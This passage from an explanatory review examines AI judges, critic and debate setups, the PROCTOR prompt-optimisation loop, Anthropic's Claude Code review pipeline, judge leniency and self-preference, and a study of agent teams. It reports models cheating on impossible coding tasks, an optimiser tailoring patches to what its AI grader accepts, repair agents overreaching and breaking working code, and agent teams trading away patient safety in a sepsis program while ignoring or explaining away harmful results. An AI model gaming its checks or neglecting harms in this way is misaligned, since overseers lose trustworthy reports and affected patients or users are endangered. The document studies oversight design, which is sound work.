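The Optimizer keeps the objections to its earlier drafts in memory during these retries and discards them before the next cycle. This makes revision faster, but it also shows the Optimizer what this Teacher will accept. Wahi admits that a patch that succeeds on the third attempt may be better tailored to the Teacher without being a better patch.

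Repeated attempts would be risky even if the Optimizer learned nothing. If the Teacher wrongly approves a bad patch 20% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a bad patch has a 49% chance of being approved within three attempts (1 − 0.8³). If the Optimizer learned from the objections, that chance could rise.

Zhong and colleagues found that letting models resubmit programs after seeing which tests had failed raised the average pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on impossible tasks from 33% to 38%. The feedback came from tests, not an AI judge, so the comparison with PROCTOR is indirect.

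They also found that letting models stop and ask for a person to look at the task cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. PROCTOR's Optimizer could have a similar option to report that a failing case looks wrong, which might have saved the tax rules.

### What each gate costs

Wahi recorded the full token use of one run on the 100-case suite:

| Gate | Approximate cost |
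|---|---|
| Fixed checks | Almost nothing |
| Teacher's grading | Around 10,000 tokens |
| Running the tests again | 45 million tokens |

The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, or 0.03% of the total. The tests averaged 450,000 tokens per case and took up most of the 14-minute cycle.

The order of the gates therefore makes sense on cost alone. At these prices, the Teacher covers its cost if it stops even one patch in a few thousand from reaching the tests. So a developer can reasonably keep a Teacher that is often wrong, as long as its approval isn't final. Its wrongful rejections could do more harm than its wrongful approvals, because they discard useful patches before anyone has tested them. The table of rejections covers only the fixed gates, so it doesn't show how often the Teacher wrongly rejected a patch.

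### Small suites and the rule that keeps a patch

Test results are better evidence than the Teacher's opinion, but results from a small suite can also mislead. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better. They then compared each loop's final score with the model's accuracy on 600 fresh questions. Loops that reused the same 16 test questions overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points, while those with 256 questions overstated it by 1 to 5 points.

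The reason is that a new prompt may do better on 16 questions by chance, and the loop keeps it because it can't distinguish luck from real progress. This probably affects PROCTOR less, because it tests one patch at a time over about five iterations, while these loops compared four candidates in each of up to 20 rounds. But seven of its nine contract suites have fewer than 20 cases, and for those Wahi doesn't set aside any cases that the Optimizer never sees, which could detect the problem.

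Wahi split the largest suite into 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. An optimisation run raised the score by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out ones, which amounts to nine and two more correct answers. This is the only result that Wahi defends as evidence that a new prompt works on unseen contracts, but two more correct answers out of 19 could easily be luck.

A stricter rule for keeping patches is one possible response. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) found that when loops kept any change that raised the score, 30% to 42% of the accepted changes brought no real benefit. It proposes a betting game instead. The loop starts with a stake of 1 and considers only cases where exactly one of the old and new prompts succeeds. In each case, it multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the new prompt succeeds and by 0.5 if the old one does, and it accepts the change once the stake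 reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

Even with no losses, the new prompt needs eight wins, since 1.5⁷ is about 17 and 1.5⁸ is about 26. In a suite of nine cases, a patch would have to fix eight of them and break none. PROCTOR's smaller suites don't contain enough information for a test this strict. Hu and Tang also found that the stricter rules in their main experiment didn't produce better prompts over whole runs. They recommend measuring the final result on questions the loop has never used. With 64 such questions, the estimate of progress was right on average but typically off by about six points.

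The evidence has other limits. Every component used models from one family, so the Teacher may share errors with the Optimizer whose work it grades. Nobody knows whether models from another family would fail in the same ways. The pass rates come from single runs, and Wahi has left PROCTOR's overall results, including a comparison with another optimizer, to a companion paper. The field report documents several real failures well, but it can't show that PROCTOR produces better prompts than a simpler loop with the same tests.

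### A proposed judge with score caps

Because rewriting the rubric had not cured the code judge's generosity, Wahi proposes dividing its work among four roles:

- The Examiner lists the facts, such as which resources the program opens, whether it closes them, and what the tests cover. It may not comment on quality.
- The Advocate argues for the highest score that those facts support.
- The Challenger argues for a low score and looks for serious defects.
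- The Adjudicator checks the Challenger's findings against the Examiner's list, then gives its reasons and the scores, in that order.

This is a judged debate with assigned sides and mandatory score caps. A confirmed critical leak or unhandled failure limits the robustness score to 2. A single huge file, or data that any part of the program can change, limits the maintainability score to 2. The overall score can't be higher than any individual score of 3 or below. The Challenger has to establish that a defect exists, but no one can argue about how much it matters.

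One program in the code suite kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash the service. The single judge gave it 4 for robustness, and a human expert gave it 1. A cap would limit the score to at most 2, however well the Advocate described the rest of the code.

The same rigidity would magnify a false alarm. If the Challenger mistook normal memory use for a leak and the Adjudicator agreed, the rules would cap sound code at 2 for robustness and therefore at 2 overall. A program with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 3 couldn't get more than 3 overall, although a person might reasonably give it a 4. The design also relies heavily on the Examiner, because the other roles must argue from its list and a defect it leaves out may never come up.

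Wahi has not tested this judge and makes no claims about its performance. There is reason for caution, because tuning rounds 3 and 5 both added score caps to the single judge's prompt and neither improved agreement. The model could misapply those caps because they were only text in its prompt. The new caps might work better if ordinary code enforced them, but a model would still decide whether each defect was real.

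Some benchmarks already enforce such limits by formula. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a program that lacks an essential property can't score above a set limit, for example 0.60, and one that alters the project's own tests can score zero. AI judges control less than 1% of the total weight. *KWBench* (2026), which covers professional work, gives zero to any work that fails a mandatory criterion. Other work scores 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i, where g and i are the shares of desirable and ideal criteria it meets. If covering the liability clause were mandatory, a contract review that missed it would score zero even if it were well formatted.

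Those benchmarks have an advantage over the proposed judge because they include essential criteria written in advance for each task. The Challenger would have to find the defects in unfamiliar code by itself. Wahi also warns that the Advocate and Challenger might fail to address each other's arguments and leave the Adjudicator more confident but no more accurate, even though the process uses four model calls instead of one.

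## Finders, checkers and human approval: code review at Anthropic

PROCTOR was one engineer's system for improving prompts. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also combines AI judgement with fixed checks, but on a much larger scale and in software it ships to customers. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the process. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code, so fast that people can hardly read every line. Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, went from about 2,500 changes per day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

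The team wants most changes to merge (join the shared code) with at most one person involved, without a rise in incidents or reverts (merged changes it has to undo). It tracks how many people approve each change and how long the change waits for them. It also counts the time people spend repairing bad code, because a rushed approval saves no time if it leads to a long repair.

### One change from start to finish

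A change reaches the team as a pull request, a page that shows the edited lines and collects comments and approvals. Claude is usually the proposer, working on a person's instructions. The other two jobs change hands several times:

| Step | Attacker | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull request | Claude runs the tests, the build and a style checker, and a second agent reads the change | No formal decision; Claude fixes what turns up |
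| Required automatic checks | The tests and other checks | A rules-based judge: any failure blocks the merge |
| Bug review | Several Claude agents, searching in parallel | Other Claude agents vote on each finding, and open findings block the merge |
| Security review | A separate Claude pass | Open findings block the merge |
| Approval | Human reviewers, if the change needs any | No person, one or two, depending on a risk classifier |
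| Merge queue | The automatic checks again, on the latest shared code | A rules-based judge |
| Release | Nobody by design, but employees and early users run into defects | The author and the engineer on call, who correct the change or withdraw it |

Suppose the renewal-date function with the leap-day bug were part of Claude Code's billing code. Claude writes it and runs the existing tests, which all pass because none uses 29 February. A second agent then reads the change in a fresh context, seeing the code but not the conversation that produced it. This keeps the first agent's reasons for trusting the code from influencing the second. But the second agent is also Claude, and it may overlook the leap day too.

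The required checks pass for the same reason the first tests did. Meanwhile, several agents look for bugs, and one examines what the code does on 29 February 2028. Its finding is itself a proposal, and the voting agents both attack it and decide whether it stands. The process then ranks the surviving findings by severity.

Voting reduces false alarms, but it can't recover a bug that no finder reported, and it may discard real bugs that finders did report. In an invented example, code has 100 bugs, and the finders report 80 of them along with 40 false alarms. If the voters keep 90% of the real bugs and 10% of the false alarms, the author sees 76 findings, of which 72 are real bugs. This list is much more reliable than the original 120 findings, but it misses 28 bugs instead of 20.

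The leap-day finding survives the vote and blocks the merge. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, writes that an AI agent commonly starts fixing an issue from the review, so the author returns to a pull request that has already been updated once. If the agent also adds a test for 29 February, the automatic checks will guard against the bug's return. Without that test, catching the bug again would depend on a review agent thinking of the date.

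Next, the classifier reads the change and sets how many people must approve it. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's commentary on the process, these include billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that configure the automatic checks. The configuration files matter because anyone who can edit them can switch off the rules-based judge.

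The renewal function is billing code, so a person has to approve it. According to Anthropic's training material, the reviewer judges intent and risk, while agents do most of the line-by-line search. The reviewer may not know the surrounding code well. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of the codebase.

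Under the team's goal, the one person involved can be the author, who is independent of the model but not of the proposal. The author may have given Claude the specification that left out the leap day. Outside the protected areas, if the classifier wrongly places a risky change in the lowest tier, no person has to approve it.

After approval, the merge queue runs the checks again on the latest shared code with the change added. This catches changes that work separately but not together, such as when a colleague has renamed a function that the renewal code calls. The team then releases the change behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off), first to employees, then to users of the newest version, and later to everyone else. Staged release works well for catching a bug that crashes the program on startup, but it wouldn't reveal the leap-day bug until February 2028.

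### Why the outcomes don't isolate the roles

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. A lower share doesn't necessarily mean fewer reverts. For example, if a team merges 1,000 changes and reverts 5% of them, it reverts 50, but if it later merges 2,000 and reverts 3%, it reverts 60.

The figures also do not show that separating finders from checkers caused the improvement. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a product announcement from March, describes agents that look for bugs and then verify them, and states that the company already ran this system on nearly every pull request. The separation was therefore not new in June. Better models, better tests or smaller changes may explain part of the fall in reverts.

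The revert rate can also fall without any drop in defects. Instead of reverting a faulty change, the team can switch off the flag or "fix forward" (merge a correction on top of the change). Fixing forward becomes easier as agents get faster. The team also published its figures on 15 October, which left less time for the September changes to go wrong.

To measure the effect of role separation, the team would have to randomly assign code changes either to review in which the same agents find and check bugs or to review in which separate agents do each job. Both kinds of review would need to use the same model and number of tokens. The team would then compare the defects each kind missed.

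### Fifty rounds in one night

Open findings block a merge and an agent often makes the repairs, so review and repair can repeat many times without human involvement. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. At the product's March price of $15 to $25 per review, 50 full reviews would cost $750 to $1,250. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change.

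Without a cap on rounds, such a loop ends only when the reviewer has nothing left to report, and a thorough reviewer usually has something. In Anthropic's March figures, 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines drew at least one finding. If that chance stayed the same every round, 59% of them would still draw findings in the third round (0.84³). Good repairs should lower the chance each round, but perhaps not by much.

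One reason is that old code has a nearly endless supply of bugs. InfoQ also reports that the team's reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. These findings can be valuable. In the storage software TrueNAS, for example, the reviewer found an older bug that wiped the stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. But the author of a small change can't be expected to repair the whole codebase before merging. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* product page shows that the product now labels each finding Important, Nit or Pre-existing, so a team can at least handle old bugs separately.

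Another reason is that repairs can create new bugs. Imbue (2026), an AI company, had a second model make repairs based on comments from Anthropic's reviewer. The second model often changed more than the comment required and broke working code, which Imbue calls overreach. In one case, Claude Opus had restructured part of Ansible, a tool for managing computers, across ten files and scored 16 out of 17. The reviewer then raised three minor quality issues: a memory leak, a doubled full stop and some unused code.

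Imbue varied how much of each comment the repairing model saw, from the full text of more than 6,000 characters to a summary of under 1,000, and concluded that more detail makes it easier for the model to overreach. This seems to contradict the RvB experiment, where Huang and colleagues credited detailed reports with keeping the blue agent's edits on target. The results may differ because a report of a successful break-in gives the model a definite cause to remove, while a long discussion of code quality can suggest many further edits.

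A change that still has serious problems after three repairs may have the wrong design, which a fourth repair won't fix. The cap returns the problem to the author, who can start again or split the change up. But it can also stop a review that is still finding real bugs. The developer paddo has no cap, and reviews of one of paddo's own pull requests, on refunds, found new bugs round after round. Many were real, but some may have come from the previous round's repairs.

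### Scoring the reviewer on past incidents

The team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer. It adopts new prompts, tools or models for the reviewer only if they raise the score on these cases. PROCTOR has a similar rule for patches, but only requires that the score doesn't fall.

Incidents are a good source of test cases because they reveal defects that review missed, and the harm is known. A reviewer's ordinary findings don't show what it missed. The test set also needs harmless changes, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

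Chance can also mislead the team into thinking an updated reviewer is better. Suppose the old reviewer catches a certain kind of bug half the time. The incidents come from the bugs it missed, so running it on them again would catch about half. An updated reviewer that also catches half is therefore no better. A fair test compares the updated reviewer with several fresh runs of the old one, rather than with its original failures.

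The cases also cover only harm that somebody noticed and traced to a change. The leap-day bug would not be among them until 2028.

### What the 1% leaves out

Anthropic sells the bug review as a product called Code Review. In March, Anthropic reported these results from its own use:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive comments | 54%, up from 16% before |
| Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |
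| Large pull requests (over 1,000 lines) with findings | 84%, with 7.5 issues on average |
| Small pull requests (under 50 lines) with findings | 31%, with 0.5 issues on average |
| Average time per review | About 20 minutes |
| Average price per review | $15–25 |

Reviews have since become faster. When Anthropic opened the product to all its business customers in October, most reviews took 6 to 10 minutes, according to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *Anthropic Claude Code 程式碼審查全面開放 效率提升三倍*.

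The share of pull requests that received a substantive comment rose from 16% to 54%. One useful comment flagged a single changed line that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. But the measure counts comments, not bugs, so the 46% of pull requests without a substantive comment may include both sound code and missed defects. If reviews cost the same with or without such a comment, the March price works out to between $28 and $46 per pull request that received one.

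The figure of under 1% is the share of the reviewer's findings that engineers rejected, so it measures false alarms. It doesn't count missed bugs, because engineers can only reject findings that the reviewer reports. Two reviewers that each report 1,000 issues, 990 of them real, would both have a 1% rate of incorrect findings. But if one reviewed code with 1,100 bugs and the other reviewed code with 9,900, the first would have found 90% of the bugs and the second 10%.

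Defects did get through at Anthropic, though they would not affect the 1% figure. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026) traces complaints about worse answers to three changes that had reached users. One altered caching (storing data for reuse) and dropped the model's earlier reasoning, another changed the default amount of reasoning, and the third told the model to be less wordy. Since Anthropic was reviewing nearly every pull request with Claude, these changes probably went through that review too. The second and third were deliberate choices, which an agent looking for coding errors is unlikely to flag.

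Even as a measure of false alarms, the figure is probably too low. An engineer in a hurry may ignore a wrong finding without marking it, and one who believes the finding won't mark it either. The problem gets worse when an agent does the repairs, because a false finding can lead to an unnecessary edit before any person has read the finding.

### From comments to approvals

In March, Anthropic stressed that Code Review would not approve pull requests and that approval was "still a human call". The product documentation, *Code Review*, also states that findings don't block a merge, so customers received only advice, whereas the Claude Code team has a merge gate.

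This division of work changed in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced two new agents, both still in beta. PR Steward fixes failed checks and problems found in review, but Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals can approve routine changes if the customer's written policy allows it. Claude can therefore write, review, repair and approve a change, although a separate agent does each job.

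If several rules in the policy match a change, the strictest one applies, according to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* documentation. The program reads the policy from the main version of the code, not from the pull request, so a change can't loosen the rules for its own approval. Customers can require a person to approve sensitive code and choose whether the author can be that person. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in an observe-only mode, in which Claude posts its decision but approves nothing. It also warns that the system may miss bugs.

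An observation period lets a team compare Claude's decisions with those of its own reviewers. How much agreement should reassure the team depends on how good those reviewers are, and the comparison can't reveal a bug that both they and Claude miss.

### Claude reviewing Claude

When Anthropic launched the product, some users objected to a single model doing everything. InfoQ (2026) quoted one who noted that Claude would both write and review the code and said, "This does not even meet minimum safety standard." The October description of the team's process didn't resolve this objection because, as paddo points out, the bug hunters, the voters and the security pass are all Claude.

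Fresh contexts and votes help with errors that vary from one run to the next, but not with mistakes that every copy of Claude makes.

Some errors repeat across runs of the same model. The developer had models redo real changes to a large codebase and graded the results with the tests from the original fixes. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction at all four effort settings, while Claude Sonnet never left it out in 80 runs. Switching to a different model doesn't always fix the error, because on one change no model passed. These are a few cases from one codebase, and controlled studies give a better estimate of how common shared errors are.

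The developer's review process therefore adds a model from another company. After Claude reviews a change, OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Gemini reviews it again. Claude then checks each new finding against the code and discards those it considers false. The logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 597 reports by these second models, of which 51 followed a Claude review of the same change. In 45 of those 51, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

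Some of the bugs were clearly important. Claude had passed one program that counted a refund twice after a payment timed out, a bug that Codex and Grok each noticed independently. It had also passed one that let a user read other people's files by disguising the slashes in a file path.

But some of the 51 reviews covered the same change. The second models reported 44 serious bugs across only about 10 changes, and the pull request on refunds accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Without that pull request, 17 of the remaining reviews, which number at most 39, found a serious bug. That rate of at least 44% is still high, but it comes from very few changes.

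The developer lists further weaknesses. Claude reviewed the code at medium effort, so a more thorough setting might have caught some of the bugs. In some cases, new code was added between the two reviews, so some bugs that Claude appeared to miss may not have been there when it did its review. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and the developer only spot-checked them.

The logs also lack the most important comparison, a second review by Claude. A second review by any company's model might find bugs that the first one missed. The advantage of using a different model would be small if another Claude review had found a serious bug in 25 of the 51 cases, but large if it had found one in only five cases.

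Claude's part in checking the findings is a problem too. The other company's model is the attacker, but Claude still decides which of its objections count. If Claude missed a bug because it misunderstands some part of the code, it may reject a correct report of that bug for the same reason. The report would then appear in the logs among the quarter that were wrong.

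## The cases compared: bias, dependence and cost

The seven cases assign attacking and deciding to different components, but in each case some of those components rely on the same model or evidence.

| Case | Attacker | Decider | Can argument sway the decision? | What the parts depend on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2018 debate proposal | Each debater attacks the other | A person | Yes | The debaters may be copies of one model, and the judge relies on what they reveal | None for a working system |
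| Critic and weaker judge, from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | A second copy of the proposer | A weaker model from the same family | Yes | The judge often tries only examples that the proposer or critic supplied | About 31,000 tokens per programming problem, or 60,000 with rebuttals |
| Debate training, from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | The proposer's own model, rewarded for winning | A smaller model from the same family | Yes | One model learns both sides | More training steps, with half of each batch spent on the critic |
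| D3 | An advocate for each answer attacks the other answer | A jury of five personas | Yes | One model plays every role, and jurors see the judge's scores | 3,050 to 4,650 tokens per comparison, against 850 for a single judge |
| RvB, from Huang and colleagues | A red agent | A repeat of the attack and a check that the service works | No | One model attacks and repairs, and the verdict is only as good as the service check | 5.11 million tokens for ten vulnerabilities |
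| PROCTOR, from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* | Nobody attacks the new patch | Fixed checks, an AI Teacher and test results | Partly | All roles use one model family, and the test results rely on labels and AI graders | 45 million tokens to rerun 100 cases, and 15,000 for the AI roles |
| Anthropic's code review | Several Claude agents | Automatic tests, voting Claude agents and sometimes a person | Partly | Claude writes, searches and votes | $15 to $25 per review in March 2026 |

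Apart from the 2018 proposal, every case used one model family for all the AI roles in a review, at least in its main experiments. This makes the experiments easier to interpret, because a gain can't come from adding a better model from another developer. But the cases therefore provide little evidence about how much a different model would help.

### Do judges favour their own work?

You et al. list preferences for long text and for a model's own style of output among the weaknesses of single AI judges. The preference for its own style, or self-preference, matters most when the same model writes and judges. It is hard to measure because a judge that gives its own text a high score may be right.

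*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), on AI assessments of the risk that merchants pose, compares each judge's score with the average of the other judges' scores. If one of five judges gives its own text 9 points and the other four give it 7, the apparent bias is 2 points. Including the judge's own score would raise the average to 7.4 and reduce the apparent bias to 1.6 points. With five judges, this mistake always hides a fifth of the bias.

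The other judges can be wrong too. If the text deserved a 9, this method would count a correct score as bias. Questions with known answers allow a cleaner test, because a judge that favours itself would accept its own wrong answers more often than equally plausible wrong answers from other models.

The available figures suggest that self-preference is modest on average. In *Language Model Council* (2024), 20 models judged one another's answers on highly subjective tasks. The average judge had a self-bias score of 0.03, or 0.07 counting only votes that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. The order of the answers decided about half of its votes, as it chose whichever came first in 30% of comparisons and whichever came second in another 21%. The self-bias and order figures use different scales, the models date from 2024, and an average can hide a few judges that strongly favour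 themselves.

The paper also concludes that pooling the votes kept self-preference from affecting the rankings. That makes sense with 20 different models, since each model casts only one vote in 20 on its own work. Pooling wouldn't work for a jury like D3's, where all five jurors run on the same model and will probably favour its writing if the model does.

### Fourteen lenient judges

The evidence of leniency is much stronger. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and all 14 then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled about 6,000 comments from six of the models and found that 7.6% were invalid because they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

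Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. This weakness is hard to see from their overall accuracy. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted every comment would be right 92% of the time. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, the research group's summary, describes such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything".

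Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues present this as a poor tradeoff, but Gemini was better at telling valid comments from invalid ones than a judge with the typical rates, with a Youden's J of 0.37 compared with 0.21. Even so, among 1,000 typical comments, it would reject about 150 valid ones to catch 41 of the 76 invalid ones.

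The instructions may have contributed to the leniency by attributing the feedback to a teaching assistant, whom a model may be less likely to overrule. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current judges may do better. Some judges are also strict, as the code reviewers in the BOBA experiment were.

### What a minority veto achieves

A majority vote among the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges object. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid comments but still caught only 30.9% of the invalid ones.

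The veto looks better on the measure that the researchers cared about most, which was the share of each model's comments that are valid. A developer might use this share to choose between models. The veto's estimate was never more than 2.8 percentage points off for any of the six models with human labels, while the worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 points. (The researchers also used those labels to choose the threshold of four, so the veto might do slightly worse on new models.)

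Such an estimate can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Of 1,000 comments, 924 are valid. The veto rejects about 42 of these and 23 of the 76 invalid ones, 65 in total. The estimated share of valid comments is 93.5%, close to the true 92.4%, although nearly two thirds of the rejected comments are valid.

Jain and colleagues got even closer by correcting for each judge's leniency. Suppose a judge accepts a share *a* of valid comments and rejects a share *r* of invalid ones. If a share *g* of a model's comments is valid, the judge will pass a share *p* of them:

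p = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Solving for g gives

g = (p − (1 − r)) / (a + r − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. For example, if a judge with rates of 96% and 25% passes 93% of a new model's comments, then g is (0.93 − 0.75) / 0.21, or about 86%. If it passes 92%, g is about 81%. A one-point change in the pass rate moves the estimate by almost five points, because a judge with a low J provides little information. Jain and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting the rates of all 14 judges together, using human labels for five models. Their largest error was then 1.2 points.

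This correction helps a developer compare models, but it can't identify which comments are invalid, so it doesn't help a component that has to accept or reject a single contract or program.

### Mistakes that every judge makes

All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid comments (a caption in the paper gives 29%). If each judge missed 80% of them independently, all 14 would miss only about 4%. Under the same assumption, a majority vote would catch about 1%, but it caught 19%. The judges therefore tended to catch the same invalid comments as well as miss the same ones.

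These judges came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so using models from several companies doesn't remove shared errors. Some invalid comments may be hard to recognise, and some human labels may be wrong. But a mistake that no judge flags will get through under any voting rule, even one that rejects the work on a single objection.

Variety among judges can still be useful. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes earlier research in which a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge, at up to seven times lower cost. It also reports how far the judges' scores differ, as a sign that an answer is disputed. Wide disagreement is a good reason to ask a person, but agreement is weak evidence that the work is sound, because the judges also agree when they all miss the same error.

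Neither the logs of second-model code reviews nor the debate pairings Elasky and colleagues tested can show how much a different model family adds.

### Which biases a new role can reduce

Some biases come from the way a system presents the work to the judge, and adding a role or a step can reduce them even if every component uses the same model. Running each comparison in both orders exposes position bias. A critic counters a one-sided defence, and a reviewer with a fresh context doesn't see the author's reasons for trusting the code.

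Other biases come from the model's knowledge or values, and these can remain even when it plays several roles. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an AI judge that gave a user-interface component 4 out of 5, while a human expert gave it 2. The component kept subscribing to events and never unsubscribed, so it would gradually fill memory. If the judge had overlooked this, a second copy told to look for leaks might have found it. But the same judge noticed that another program silently discarded errors, and approved. A challenger running on that model may not object, and if it does, an adjudicator running on the same model may side with the author.

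The same problem affects judgements about explanations. In one of the contract suites, the agent and a human reviewer both flagged a clause that set a revenue target. The agent explained that the contractor couldn't control revenue, while the reviewer wrote that the clause belonged in a different type of contract. Both objections are reasonable, but the AI judge failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing. Wahi lists this as an open problem that no fixed check solves.

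Fixed rules avoid such judgements during the review, but someone still has to make them when writing the rules. For example, PROCTOR's overlap threshold favours long quotations, and its faulty labels penalised correct findings. The word limit in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* removed a bias towards long critiques but introduced one against defects that take many words to explain.

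An error in a rule is usually easier to deal with than an error in a model's judgement, because anyone can read the rule, the error recurs the same way each time, and one correction fixes all future cases. Many developers seem to prefer rules for these reasons. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, classified 50 published procedures for running AI agents without step-by-step instructions. In 70% of them, the main check was a fixed test or a written rule, and in 22% it was an AI judge. Where an AI judge is unavoidable, Macedo recommends using a different model from the one that did the work. Macedo didn't measure how well the procedures worked.

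### Two checkers and the defects they both miss

The cost of shared errors is easiest to see with numbers. All of the numbers in this example are invented.

A company receives 1,000 proposals, of which 200 are defective. An attacker misses 40% of the defects and a judge misses 30%. Either can block a proposal, so a defect gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and 24 defects get through.

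Now suppose that their misses are correlated. If the attacker misses a share *a* of the defects, the judge misses a share *b*, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = ab + ρ√[a(1 − a) b(1 − b)]

With a correlation of 0.5 between the checkers' misses, the probability that both miss a defect is 0.12 + 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.232. About 46 defects get through, nearly twice as many as if the misses were independent, although each checker's own miss rate is unchanged.

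The judge alone would let 60 defects through. An independent attacker prevents 36 of them, while one with a correlation of 0.5 prevents only 14. At a correlation of about 0.8, the attacker finds nothing that the judge would have missed. If the correlation stayed at 0.5, the attacker would have to cut its miss rate to about 14% to provide as much protection as an independent attacker that misses 40% of the defects.

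The company might then require the attacker to reproduce every defect it reports, for instance with a failing test. If the attacker can reproduce 80% of its true findings and none of its false ones, it blocks 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the defects instead of 60%, so its miss rate rises to 52%. With independent misses, 0.52 × 0.3 × 200, or about 31 defects, get through instead of 24.

In return, the company blocks fewer sound proposals. Suppose the attacker wrongly objects to 10% of the 800 sound proposals and the judge wrongly rejects 5%, independently of each other. Without the reproduction rule, they together block 14.5% of the sound proposals, or 116. With the rule, only the judge's 40 wrongful rejections remain. The company therefore accepts about seven more defects but blocks 76 fewer sound proposals. That is a good trade unless an accepted defect costs more than about ten times as much as a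 blocked sound proposal, as it might in software for a medical device.

| Arrangement | Defects that pass | Sound proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 | 40 |
| Attacker and judge, independent misses | 24 | 116 |
| Attacker and judge, misses correlated at 0.5 | 46 | 116 |
| Attacker must reproduce findings, independent misses | 31 | 40 |
| Attacker must reproduce findings, original misses correlated at 0.5 | 49 | 40 |

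The last row rests on the assumption that the attacker is equally likely to reproduce a finding whether or not the judge would have caught the defect. Under that assumption, the rule lets through about three extra defects instead of seven. An attacker whose errors are correlated with the judge's finds few defects that the judge misses, so the company loses little by discarding some of the attacker's findings. The rule is therefore most attractive when the attacker and the judge tend to miss the same defects, as two copies of one model may.

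The result depends heavily on the 80% figure. That figure may be reasonable for crashes in a program, but it may be close to zero for objections that a contract is unfair or that code will be hard to maintain. The judge would then gain almost nothing from the attacker. The assumption that nobody can reproduce a false finding is also optimistic, because an attacker can write a mistaken test that a correct program fails.

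### Why agents in a team check less

The example treats each checker's miss rate as fixed, but a checker may do less work when another one is present. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports signs of this. On code, the gpt-oss judge did some checking of its own in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only an answer, but in only 16% when it also read a critique. The share fell from 61% to 25% for the judge in the smaller Qwen pair, while the judges in the three successful pairings kept checking.

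In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in teams that build software. They gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. The manager divided the task into eight parts, and in the basic version the programmers couldn't talk to one another.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only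 14.

Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone because someone else might deal with it. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. The programmers tended to keep to their own part of the code. When agents saw a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained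 it away or left it to someone else.

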